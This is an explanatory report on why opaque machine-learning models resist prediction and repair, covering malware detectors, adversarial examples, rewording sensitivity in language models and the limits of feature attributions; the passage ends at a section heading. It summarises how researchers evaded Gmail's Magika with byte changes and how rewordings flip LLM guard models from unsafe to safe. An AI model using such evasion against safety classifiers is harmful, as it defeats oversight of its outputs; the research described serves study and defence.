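# Why black-box machine learning makes it hard to predict how input changes affect outputs and to troubleshoot robustness

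## What is the argument, and what does "black box" mean in it?

In black-box machine learning, people can observe a learned model's outputs but cannot follow how it reaches them. Such models now classify email attachments, programs and network traffic as harmless or malicious. A common argument in computer security is that relying on them is dangerous, because people who cannot follow a model cannot tell how it will respond when an input changes, or troubleshoot it with any confidence when it fails. The argument concerns robustness, which means that a model continues to behave correctly when inputs differ from the data it learned from.

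Gmail, for example, uses a neural network (a model made of many layers of simple, connected calculations) to identify the type of an attached file, so that it can pass the file to a malware scanner built for that type. The network, Magika, uses only 1,536 bytes of each file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers changed 13 bytes of malicious files and found that Magika misidentified them in 90% of cases, though the files still worked as intended. They also sent a similarly altered malicious PDF between two of their own Gmail accounts, and it arrived. Anyone could inspect Magika's parameters, and a calculation on them can identify which bytes to change in a particular file. But the calculation doesn't give a reason an engineer could write down, such as a rule about what a PDF must contain, so it gives little idea of which other files would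 be misidentified. The researchers then designed a defence, now in use at Gmail, against which a well-resourced attacker has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

### Scores, thresholds and training data

Magika is a classifier, a learned model that assigns an input to a category. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A malware detector, for example, might score each program between 0 and 1 and block those above a threshold its operators choose. A lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more clean software, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that a public detector released with the EMBER2024 dataset finds 94.48% of the malware in its test set at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean files.

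The score depends on input features, each a measured property of the input. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes every Windows program by 2,568 numbers, which cover its size, how often each byte value occurs, matches with 76 suspicious or informative strings, and details of its headers and digital signature. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. In *EMBER2024*, a file is labelled malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it, and clean if none does on a re-scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared.

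Training does not separate the patterns that matter from those that happen to fit the data. Lohn (2020) explains in *Hacking AI* that a model learns everything it can from the data, whether or not its builders wanted it to. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, gives the example of an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The snow is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task and fails to predict it elsewhere.

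Inputs can differ from the training data by accident, which researchers call distribution shift. Malware, for example, changes from month to month, so Joyce and colleagues train on 52 weeks of files and test on the following 12. According to a brief on robustness from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures will probably also work on colour ones, but people cannot always predict which shifts will affect a model's performance.

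Inputs can also differ because someone has deliberately changed them, often slightly, to make a model misclassify them. These inputs are called adversarial examples, and the Gmail files were among them. Robustness to adversarial examples is harder to achieve because an attacker searches for the worst case and needs to find it only once. *EXE-Bench* (2026) compared Windows malware detectors under attack and found that neural networks that work directly on the program file performed poorly, except for one design and its variants. Files that real attackers have already got past other defences are also hard to detect. EMBER2024 includes 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first, and the detector that catches 94.48% of ordinary malware does substantially worse on them.

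### Three meanings of "black box"

People use "black box" for at least three situations, and the remedy differs in each.

Sometimes a model is a black box because the vendor keeps it secret. The customer buys a product that contains a classifier without knowing what the classifier is, what data it learned from or where it runs. The vendor can end this kind of secrecy by disclosing that information. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies for operators of power plants, waterworks and similar facilities, treats this as a procurement issue. It recommends that operators require disclosure in their contracts and ask for an inventory of the software's components.

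Researchers who study attacks use "black box" to describe the attacker's knowledge of the target model and access to it. In a "black-box attack", the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. In a "white-box attack", the attacker has full access to the model. Hoffman (2021) uses the terms this way in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*. In this sense, opacity gives the defender some protection, but attackers can still train a substitute model and hope that inputs that fool it will also fool the target. In the Gmail study, files with 10 bytes changed to fool a single substitute also fooled the target 35% of the time, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the target's parameters. The gap narrowed as the researchers trained more substitutes.

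In the argument about robustness, a black box is a model that people do not understand even when they can inspect all its parameters. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a CSET brief on interpretability, consider the term "not quite right" for this situation, because researchers know how the mathematical operations in a neural network work and can look up every parameter. Researchers lack a way to connect those millions or billions of numbers with the things they care about, such as why the network mistook a cat for a dog. Magika was a black box in this sense even to someone who had the whole model on a laptop.

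Security writers mostly use "black box" to mean a model whose outputs people can observe but whose reasoning they cannot follow, even when they can see its parameters. This report uses the term the same way. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a "Black Box" problem in malware detection, where a neural network can give a program a score above 0.99 without giving analysts in a security operations centre enough information to act on. CISA's guidance rightly lists "lack of explainability" separately from a vendor's lack of transparency, because a vendor could disclose every parameter without making the model any easier to understand. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from inputs to outputs.

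### A score that people can read

Rudner and Toner explain what black-box models lack by contrasting them with a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. The linear model has one main parameter for each input. It multiplies each input by its parameter and adds the results. Anyone can see how another year of schooling would change the prediction by looking at the schooling parameter.

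A spam filter can work in the same way. A hypothetical filter might have three input features: whether the subject line contains "!!!" (1 or 0), the number of links, and whether the sender is in the recipient's address book (1 or 0).

score = 2.0 × exclamation marks + 1.5 × links − 4.0 × known sender

The filter blocks any message that scores 5.0 or more. A message from a stranger with "!!!" and three links scores 2.0 + 4.5 = 6.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer drops the exclamation marks, the score falls by 2.0 to 4.5, and the message gets through. Removing one link instead would lower the score to 5.0, which is still blocked, and removing two would lower it to 3.5. We can work this out without running the filter because the change in the score is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its weight, even for messages that nobody has written yet.

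The effects of a repair are just as easy to work out. If the owner raises the weight on links from 1.5 to 2.0, the spammer's message scores 6.0 and the filter blocks it. The owner can also work out the repair's full effect before switching it on. Exactly three combinations of features change from "pass" to "block": a stranger's message with three links and no exclamation marks, a known sender's with five links and no exclamation marks, and a known sender's with four links and exclamation marks. The stranger's message may be spam or a newsletter that the recipient signed up for, and the filter is too crude to distinguish them.

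SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, works on this principle. It tests each email against a list of rules, adds up the scores of the rules that match, and compares the total with a threshold, which is 5.0 by default. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* describes a spam email that got through with a score of 1.3 on a system with a threshold of 9.0. The email's header lists the six rules that matched, and the rule for "!!!" in the subject added the most to the score. The guide advises the administrator to check how often that rule matches spam and legitimate mail before doubling its score. It adds that doubling the score would not be enough to catch this email, which anyone can confirm by adding up the scores.

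Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that in version 3 of the program a learning algorithm, the perceptron, set these weights from data, so a learned model can still be readable. According to the same page, users were puzzled that a rule for mail with an estimated 80% chance of being spam could carry a higher score than the rule for 99%. One reason is that mail in the 99% group tends to match many other rules, so its total is high enough without much help from the 99% rule. A user can see from the weight exactly how a rule changes the score, but may still need an explanation of why the weight has that value.

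A deep neural network has no such list of weights. It has far more parameters, and, as Rudner and Toner put it, each connects in complex ways with inputs and other parameters instead of tying one input feature to the output. An engineer can change the input, run the network and see what happens, but it is hard to predict the effect of a change that nobody has tried.

### The argument in four steps

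Put as a chain, the argument runs:

1. People cannot trace how the classifier gets from an input to its output.
2. So they cannot predict what a given change to the input will do to the output.
3. So when the classifier fails they cannot find the cause, and when they repair it they cannot know that the repair has worked beyond the cases they tried.
4. So anyone who relies on the classifier against an adversary runs a risk that nobody can measure.

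Rudner and Toner supply most of step 1 and some of step 2. They discuss saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a classification, and grant that these are informative. Judging from one map, for example, a network seems to recognise a sailboat partly by the ocean around it. But the maps do not help a person understand what might have led to a different outcome, which is the subject of step 2. Rudner and Toner suggest that it may be best to use simpler models wherever possible until better methods arrive. CISA goes almost directly from step 1 to step 3. It says in its guidance that a model's decision-making may be hard to understand, which makes errors hard to diagnose and correct, and it expects longer recovery times and more complicated troubleshooting as a result.

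Hoffman's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* gives the fullest version of the argument as it applies to security. Developers cannot readily find out what a deep-learning system has learned, so it is hard to work out why a deceptive input causes it to make a mistake. They also cannot test every input that might cause a mistake, because the number of combinations can be astronomical. Programmers can usually say what a patch to ordinary software does, but measures to secure a learned model often change its responses in ways that are difficult to predict. On step 4, Hoffman cites an expert who compares the security of machine learning with cryptography in the 1920s, when the most secure systems were easy to break and researchers lacked the metrics to evaluate them.

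*AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, which Hoffman published earlier the same year, concentrates on the later steps. Developers cannot patch a model as they would ordinary software. They have to retrain it, which may protect it against one set of deceptions while exposing it to another. A defence that adapts to familiar threats may develop "hidden failure modes" that only a new attack will reveal, and testing for all of them may be futile. High average accuracy also gives little protection against repeated attempts. Hoffman quotes a calculation by Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike that an attacker with 500 tries has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one past a detector that stops 99% of attempts. (This assumes the tries are independent, so the chance that the detector stops all 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.007.) The remedies Hoffman asks for include metrics for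 a system's "diagnosability".

The earlier brief says very little about whether anyone can read the model. It attributes the weakness to the fact that every model rests on assumptions about its data, and an input that violates them will fool it. That could also be true of a model that people can read easily, like the three-feature spam filter, whose weakness is easy to see. A reader could therefore accept Hoffman's conclusions about repair and risk but doubt that they follow from opacity.

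The four steps call for different evidence. Step 1 depends on what prevents people from reading a network's parameters, and on whether research into the patterns of activity inside networks has found a way round that obstacle. Step 2 would fail if some method could forecast the effect of a change. The usual candidates are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number meant to express its contribution to one output. Step 3 depends on whether surrogate models (simple, readable imitations of a black box) have revealed why security classifiers fail, and why repairs to one weakness have so often left others in place. Testing and mathematical proof challenge step 4, because both are meant to measure the risk without anyone having to understand the model. The argument as a whole can also be tested. If opacity is the source of the trouble, classifiers that people can read should be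 easier to make robust, and organisations that cannot use them should need other safeguards to make up the difference.

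## Why can't the effect of an input change be read off a network's parameters?

In the three-feature spam filter, the weight on links is 1.5, so another link adds 1.5 to the score of any message. A neural network also multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, but it does this in layers, and between the layers it switches parts of the calculation on or off depending on the input. So the effect of a feature also depends on the input, and it can't be read from any single parameter.

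### A surface with folds

The simplest switch of this kind is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is on and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise, the unit is off and outputs zero, so it contributes nothing to later layers.

The units that are off for a particular input drop out of the calculation, and the others are ordinary weighted sums. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so for this input the whole network reduces to one linear formula with one weight per feature, like the spam filter's. The same formula holds for every other input that produces the same on/off pattern. *REALM* (2026), which describes a way to build readable models out of networks, starts from this fact. Each pattern has its own formula, so a graph of the score consists of flat pieces that meet at folds where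 units switch on or off.

A network with two inputs and two units is small enough to work out in full. In this example, the inputs x1 and x2 are two measurements of network traffic, and an alarm sounds when the score is 0.5 or more.

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

score = 2 × h1 − 3 × h2

Two units allow four on/off patterns, each with its own formula. The inputs that share a pattern are those that satisfy a few linear inequalities, as *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) explains for ReLU networks in general.

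| Units on | Inputs with this pattern | Score | Slope in x1 | Slope in x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 2x1 + 2x2 − 2 | +2 | +2 |
| h2 only | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | −3x1 + 3x2 | −3 | +3 |
| both | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | −x1 + 5x2 − 2 | −1 | +5 |

Take the input x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.8. Here h1 is 0.4 and h2 is 0, so the score is 0.8 and the alarm sounds. The slope in x1 is +2, so a small increase in x1 raises the score by twice as much. Extrapolating that slope to x1 = 1.6 predicts a score of 2.8. But at x1 = 1.6, h1 is 1.4 and h2 is 0.8, so the actual score is 2.8 − 2.4 = 0.4, and the alarm stops.

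The slope was correct up to x1 = 0.8, where the score peaks at 1.2. At that point h2 switches on, and any further increase in x1 lowers the score. With x2 at 0.8, the alarm sounds only when x1 is between 0.45 and 1.5. A slope measured at one input holds only until the next fold, and we can't tell from the slope how far away that fold is.

If x1 stays at 0.6 but x2 is 0.2, h1 is off and h2 is on, the score is −1.2, and the slope in x1 is −3. Increasing x1 now lowers the score instead of raising it, because x2 helps determine which units are on. The effect of x1 therefore can't be stated without specifying x2. This dependence of one feature's effect on another's value is called an interaction.

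Interactions also make troubleshooting by changing one input at a time less reliable. Starting from the same point (0.6, 0.2), raising x1 to 1.6 changes the score by −1.4, and raising x2 to 0.8 changes it by +2.0. An engineer might add these two effects and expect a score of −0.6, but making both changes together gives 0.4.

### Too many formulas to list

This network is not a black box, because a table with four rows describes its entire behaviour. Larger networks are harder to describe this way because each extra unit can double the number of rows, so k units allow up to 2^k patterns. That is about a million for 20 units and about 8 × 10^28 for 96.

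Networks often have far fewer patterns than this limit. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained networks with 96 units to memorise arbitrary labels for random points on a plane. Their theory predicts about 4,608 pieces for a network of that size, and the number never exceeded a small multiple of that during training. A 96-unit network had roughly 96 pieces along straight lines through images of handwritten digits.

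These counts are low because the inputs could vary in only one or two directions. For a network with a single layer of m units and n inputs, Hanin and Rolnick give a standard formula for the number of pieces, which holds unless the weights happen to line up in some special way:

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. With two inputs, two units give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the table, and 96 units give 4,657. Once there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum reaches the full 2^m. A malware detector that fed EMBER2024's 2,568 numbers into one layer of 100 units would have 2^100 formulas, or about 10^30, although many of them would apply only to combinations of numbers that no real program has. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) calls listing all the formulas of a typical network "wildly impractical". *REALM* merges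 them into a few groups within which the network is roughly linear, so its readable version of the network is an approximation.

The effect of an input change can still be calculated exactly along a straight line between two inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds every fold along such a line. The paper illustrates it with a toy network that takes a loan applicant's age and income and outputs an approval score and a premium. The applicant is 20, earns $30,000 a year and expects to earn $50,000 by age 30, with steady rises in between. The folds divide the line between those two points into three pieces. The approval score stays at zero until the applicant is 23 years and four months old and then rises, while the premium falls steadily and reaches zero at 26 years and eight months.

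The same algorithm often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On three image classifiers, Sotoudeh and Thakur found averages of 2,583 to 14,065 pieces on the line from a black image to a test photograph. They also applied the algorithm to a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. As the other aircraft's distance varied, the network mostly advised a weak left turn, but it advised a strong left turn over one stretch that a check at regularly spaced distances had missed.

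An engineer who can specify an input change in advance can find out exactly what the network will do at every point along that change. But the engineer can't get an answer for all changes at once this way, because the running time of exact methods that cover the whole input space grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also measured how quickly a slope becomes inaccurate in image classifiers. They compared the slope at each original image with the slopes on the way to a version altered just enough for the network to misclassify it. The average discrepancy was more than 250%. The two-unit example therefore doesn't exaggerate the problem, since a slope in these classifiers can become badly wrong within a change small enough to count as an adversarial example.

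### Small changes that add up

People can't predict what a network will do because of its folds and interactions, but these don't fully explain why it is fragile, since a model with no folds can be fragile too.

Consider a linear score with n inputs, and an attacker who can change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

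shift = ε × n × (average size of the weights, ignoring their signs)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, one for each of three colours at each pixel. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record is 1/255. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing one input by that amount shifts the score by about 0.00004, too little to notice. Changing every input by that amount, with the directions chosen so that the effects add up, shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9.

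Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the noise typically shifts the score by about 0.015, while the worst-case shift is nearly 400 times larger. A developer who tested the model with random noise would wrongly conclude that it was very stable.

This account of adversarial examples comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). At the time, researchers suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea on logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the direction worst for the model, the error rate rose to 99%, though people could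 still read the digits. On all ten digits, changes of the same size produced error rates of 99.9% for a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% for a neural network.

This is a problem for the argument that blames opacity. The logistic regression model has one weight per pixel, so anyone can calculate what a change to any pixel will do. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument are false of this model, yet the model still fails. It is less readable than the spam filter in one respect, since Goodfellow and colleagues found that a person shown the worst-case change as a picture would not readily recognise that it relates to 3s and 7s. Small changes accumulate when an attacker can adjust many inputs, and the spam filter largely avoids this because it has only three.

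A linear model's weights give an exact limit on how far small input changes can shift its score. In the image example, changes of 1/255 per input can shift a score by at most 5.9, so they cannot flip the classification of any image whose score is further than that from the threshold. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that when the threshold is zero, a small change can flip a linear classifier's answer if the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. The flip is an error only if the true category stays the same, so the vulnerable inputs are those closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true boundary between categories.

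With a deep network, the owner has no such simple limit, because different weights apply after each fold. The attack used by Goodfellow and colleagues calculates the slope at the original input and changes every input value as if that slope held throughout. The discrepancy of more than 250% that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured is evidence against the strictest version of the linear account, and researchers have proposed several others. The attack still works, because the attacker only needs to push the score past the threshold and can run the network to check. Predicting the network's behaviour is harder, because the forecast must also get the size of the effect right, for changes that nobody has tried.

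### Rewording a text

A language model takes text as its input, and a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 1/255. The model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, so replacing one word changes many numbers at once. Language models also mostly use units that are smoother than ReLU, with slopes that change gradually. They combine these with a mechanism called attention, in which the weight on one word depends on the other words, so interactions are built into the design. The closest equivalent of a slight change is a rewording that keeps the meaning, which should leave the answer the same.

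Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on six guard models, classifiers that judge whether a chatbot's response is safe. Each gives a score between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.5. In one case, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, so a guard model classified one refusal as safe and the other as unsafe. (The second sentence does imply that the user asked for something unsafe, but the guard is supposed to judge only the response.)

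For the main experiment, a language model reworded a set of responses and then discarded the versions that had changed in meaning. Pinneri and Louizos counted a response as flipped if at least one rewording crossed the threshold. Among responses that originally scored 0.75 or more, fewer than 1% flipped with any of the guards. Depending on the guard, 24% to 83% flipped among those between 0.25 and 0.75, and 36% to 75% among those at 0.25 or below, which the guards had confidently classified as unsafe. Flips from unsafe to safe are more worrying because they would let reworded unsafe responses through, but this last group probably contained few responses, since its percentages include figures as round as 50%, 60% and 75%.

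Training the guards to give all versions of a response the same score reduced the average flip rate by 45% to 81%. The improvement was less consistent for styles not covered in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Among responses confidently classified as safe, the flip rate rose after the training from 6% to 10% for LLaMA Guard and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian.

Average accuracy can completely hide this kind of instability. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, on reworded questions about facts and mathematics. They removed random variation from the models' answers so that any difference came from the wording. They also filtered out rewordings that were nearly identical to the original or changed its meaning, and had people check about 1,250 of the question pairs.

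Rewording the questions usually changed accuracy by less than five percentage points. But when a small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, answered questions from the TruthfulQA test, its most common result across the different wordings differed from its original result on 23% of questions. Its overall accuracy did not change, because it gained as many correct answers as it lost. In the worst cases, models gave conflicting results on 47% of questions. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering did better, but GPT-4.1 still gave conflicting results on 15% of a set of school mathematics problems. Some conflicts may come from rewordings that altered the meaning, since the human checkers agreed on only 92–98% of pairs, but a stricter check did not change the conclusions.

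Newer models handle simple rewording well. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports highly consistent answers to 15 questions about bird flu, each asked 30 times in its original form and in five others. But the study measured how similar the answers were as text, so it could have missed a reversed fact in an otherwise similar answer.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, also found that changes such as switching to the passive voice had little effect, but changes to the logical form had a larger one. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of 350 questions correctly in their original form, but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. It had the most trouble when statements like "if it is raining, the ground is wet" became "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". People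 find such sentences harder too, so this is partly a failure of logic and not just sensitivity to wording.

Gu and Chen then told the models to reason harder. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4%, but the larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4's consistency on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%, while its consistency on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20% because it kept answering that the matter could not be determined. A developer who looked only at the total would have thought the setting made no difference to GPT-5.4.

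In security work, the input is often code, which a programmer can rewrite in many ways without changing what it does. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that AI agents' success rate in analysing vulnerabilities fell from 32.8% on the original programs to 19.1% after rewrites of the kind that developers make in ordinary work. Six artificial rewrites that researchers commonly use to test robustness, such as inserting code that never runs, reduced the rate only to 26.9%, so an organisation that relied on them would have underestimated the problem.

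A model's output depends on the wording of the instructions as well as the wording of the item. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tested seven models on the same tweets under different task designs. The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across 84 combinations of model and design, even though repeated runs of any one combination gave similar estimates. The variation can be smaller when only the phrasing differs. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reworded the instructions for a yes/no labelling task three times, and the new labels matched the originals between 84% and 89% of the time.

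*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) argues that vague prompts are a significant cause of this variation and shows that fuller instructions reduce it. This is a fair objection to studies that vary the prompt. It applies less to the guard model results, where the instructions stayed the same and only the response changed, or to security, where the attacker chooses the item being classified.

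In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) try to explain this sensitivity, again using the local slope. Each layer of a language model represents a prompt as a list of numbers, so they can measure the distance between two prompts at that layer. If the slope stays the same between the two prompts, the log probability of a given answer can change by at most the size of the slope times the distance. In one small model, Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones, but an image classifier trained for comparison mostly drew images of the same category closer together. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer of a language model, the model became less sensitive to wording, which is good evidence that the distance matters.

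The calculation still gives only an upper limit on how much a rewording can change the output, so it doesn't predict the actual change. The output may not change at all, even when the limit is high. The calculation also assumes that the slope stays the same between the two prompts, which becomes less plausible the further apart they are. In the two-unit network, the slope in x1 changed sign within a distance of 0.2.

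## Do feature attributions tell you what will happen if the input changes?

In the two-unit network, the slope at one input became misleading a short distance away. Some feature attribution methods rely on more than the local slope. An analyst who uses one to find out why a detector blocked a file might see a contribution of +0.31 for an unusual section name and −0.08 for a valid digital signature.

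Such a list looks like the weights in the spam filter, and people often read it that way. For example, a study of cancer trials took attributions close to zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) discusses this example and proves that two of the most popular attribution methods don't support this kind of conclusion.

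### How the methods work

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output f with respect to each feature at the current input. For feature x1, it is ∂f/∂x1.

Integrated Gradients compares the input x with a baseline b, a neutral reference such as a black image or an empty file. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the slope along the way:

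attribution of x1 = (x1 − b1) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x1(b + α(x − b)) dα

The integral is the average slope, and the bracket in front of it is how far the feature has moved from its baseline value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this the most widely used method that averages slopes along a path.

SHAP also starts from a baseline, but it switches the features to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes when it switches x1. That change depends on which features it has already switched, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

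attribution of x1 = Σ over S of |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [f(S and x1 switched) − f(S switched)]

Here p is the number of features, S is a set of features other than x1, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before x1. The result is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payout fairly among players. In practice, the software uses many training examples as baselines and tries only a sample of the orders, because there are too many to try them all.

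LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The attributions are the coefficients in that formula. The formula approximates the model only around one input, whereas the surrogate models in the next section are meant to approximate it everywhere.

In the two-unit network, the choice of method changes the sign of x1's attribution. The score is 0.8 at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.8, and 0 at a baseline where both inputs are 0. On the straight line from the baseline to this input, h2 stays off and h1 switches on 71% of the way along. The slope with respect to x1 is therefore zero until that point and +2 afterward, which averages 0.57 over the line. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the change in x1, giving an attribution of 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.34. SHAP averages the change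 in score from switching x1 to 0.6 over the two possible orders. Switching x1 before x2 takes the score from 0 to −1.8, and switching it after x2 takes the score from 0 to 0.8, so the attribution is −0.5.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +2 | +2 | not meaningful |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.34 | +0.46 | 0.8 |
| SHAP | −0.5 | +1.3 | 0.8 |

A small increase in x1 raises the score, and returning x1 to 0 while x2 stays at 0.8 lowers the score to 0 and stops the alarm. An analyst who saw SHAP's −0.5 would probably conclude the opposite, that x1 was holding the score down. SHAP's value is negative because the network would output −1.8 if x2 were 0 instead of 0.8. All the numbers in the table are correct by their own definitions.

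### Complete and linear methods

Integrated Gradients and SHAP both divide up the full 0.8 by which the score exceeds the baseline score. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients (under mild conditions on the model) and SHAP have both properties, and their supporters often cite such properties as a reason to trust them. The gradient and LIME are not complete.

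When a model has only one feature, t, completeness alone determines that feature's attribution. The attribution must equal the model's output at t minus its output at the baseline, regardless of its outputs at other inputs.

A feature's attribution can be 0, suggesting that the feature has no effect, even when changing it would change the output. For example, f(t) = |2t − 1| is 1 at t = 0, falls to 0 at t = 0.5 and rises back to 1 at t = 1. With a baseline of 0, the attribution at t = 1 is therefore 1 − 1 = 0. But the slope there is 2, so raising t to 1.1 raises the output to 1.2.

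The sign of an attribution can also mislead, because increasing a feature with a positive attribution may lower the output. For example, f(t) = min(2t, 3 − t) rises from 0 at t = 0 to a peak of 2 at t = 1 and then falls. At t = 2 the output is 1, so the attribution is +1, but raising t to 2.5 lowers the output to 0.5.

### The impossibility theorem

Each of these functions has only one fold, and a very small ReLU network can reproduce it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for complete and linear methods, no way of interpreting the attributions avoids such mistakes.

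They treat the problem as a statistical test. Someone wants to know which of two ways a model responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls. They look at the attributions for the current input and choose between the two using any rule, even a coin toss. The rule's specificity is its chance of recognising a model whose output rises, and its sensitivity is its chance of recognising one whose output falls. Each is calculated for the model of that kind that is hardest for the rule.

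Tossing a fair coin gives 0.5 for each. Always answering "falling" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Any rule that ignores the attributions has a total of exactly 1, and the theorem says that no rule based on them can beat that:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values of the feature more than δ away from the current one, which a black image or a set of training data nearly always does. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and continue as piecewise linear functions further out. ReLU networks of moderate size can satisfy this because they are piecewise linear.

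The proof exploits the freedom that a rich class of models has away from the input. A complete method compares the output at the input with the output at the baseline. If we leave the model unchanged near the input and tilt its graph further out, the baseline output moves, and we can give the attribution any value we like. So we can always construct a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution. (With several features, linearity allows the proof to adjust one feature's attribution without disturbing the others.)

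The functions min(2t, 3 − t) and t/2 are both 0 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 2, so both have an attribution of +1 at t = 2. But min(2t, 3 − t) is falling there, while t/2 is rising. Suppose a rule predicts "falling" 70% of the time when the attribution is +1. It will be right 70% of the time for min(2t, 3 − t) and 30% of the time for t/2. Changing the 70% shifts errors from one function to the other without reducing the total.

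Two models can also respond in exactly the same way to any modest change in the input but have attributions with opposite signs. The functions 3 − t and min(2t, 3 − t) are identical for every t above 1, but at the baseline the first outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. Their attributions at t = 2 are therefore −2 and +1.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that any rule will fail on some models in a rich class, but not whether, or how often, the networks people train are among them. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer the question of how often failures occur for a simple family of one-feature models, a × tⁿ − t, where a is drawn from a bell curve. At t = 1, for a range of baselines, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

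The theorem does not apply to linear models. Their attributions are each weight multiplied by the feature's distance from the baseline, so dividing by that distance gives the weight. If the change to the input is small enough, the gradient can also reliably distinguish features that matter from those that don't. Integrated Gradients and SHAP fail even then, because they still depend on what the model does at a distant baseline. The theorem also does not cover people who have other information, such as the results of running the model on altered inputs.

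To test ordinary networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on subjects such as wine and credit applications, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict both which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

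SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some tabular datasets, but nothing indicated in advance which ones. On images, every method was close to guessing, but this matters less because each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know what one pixel does. The tabular results are more worrying because security classifiers, such as those trained on EMBER2024, use tabular features.

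### Running the model instead

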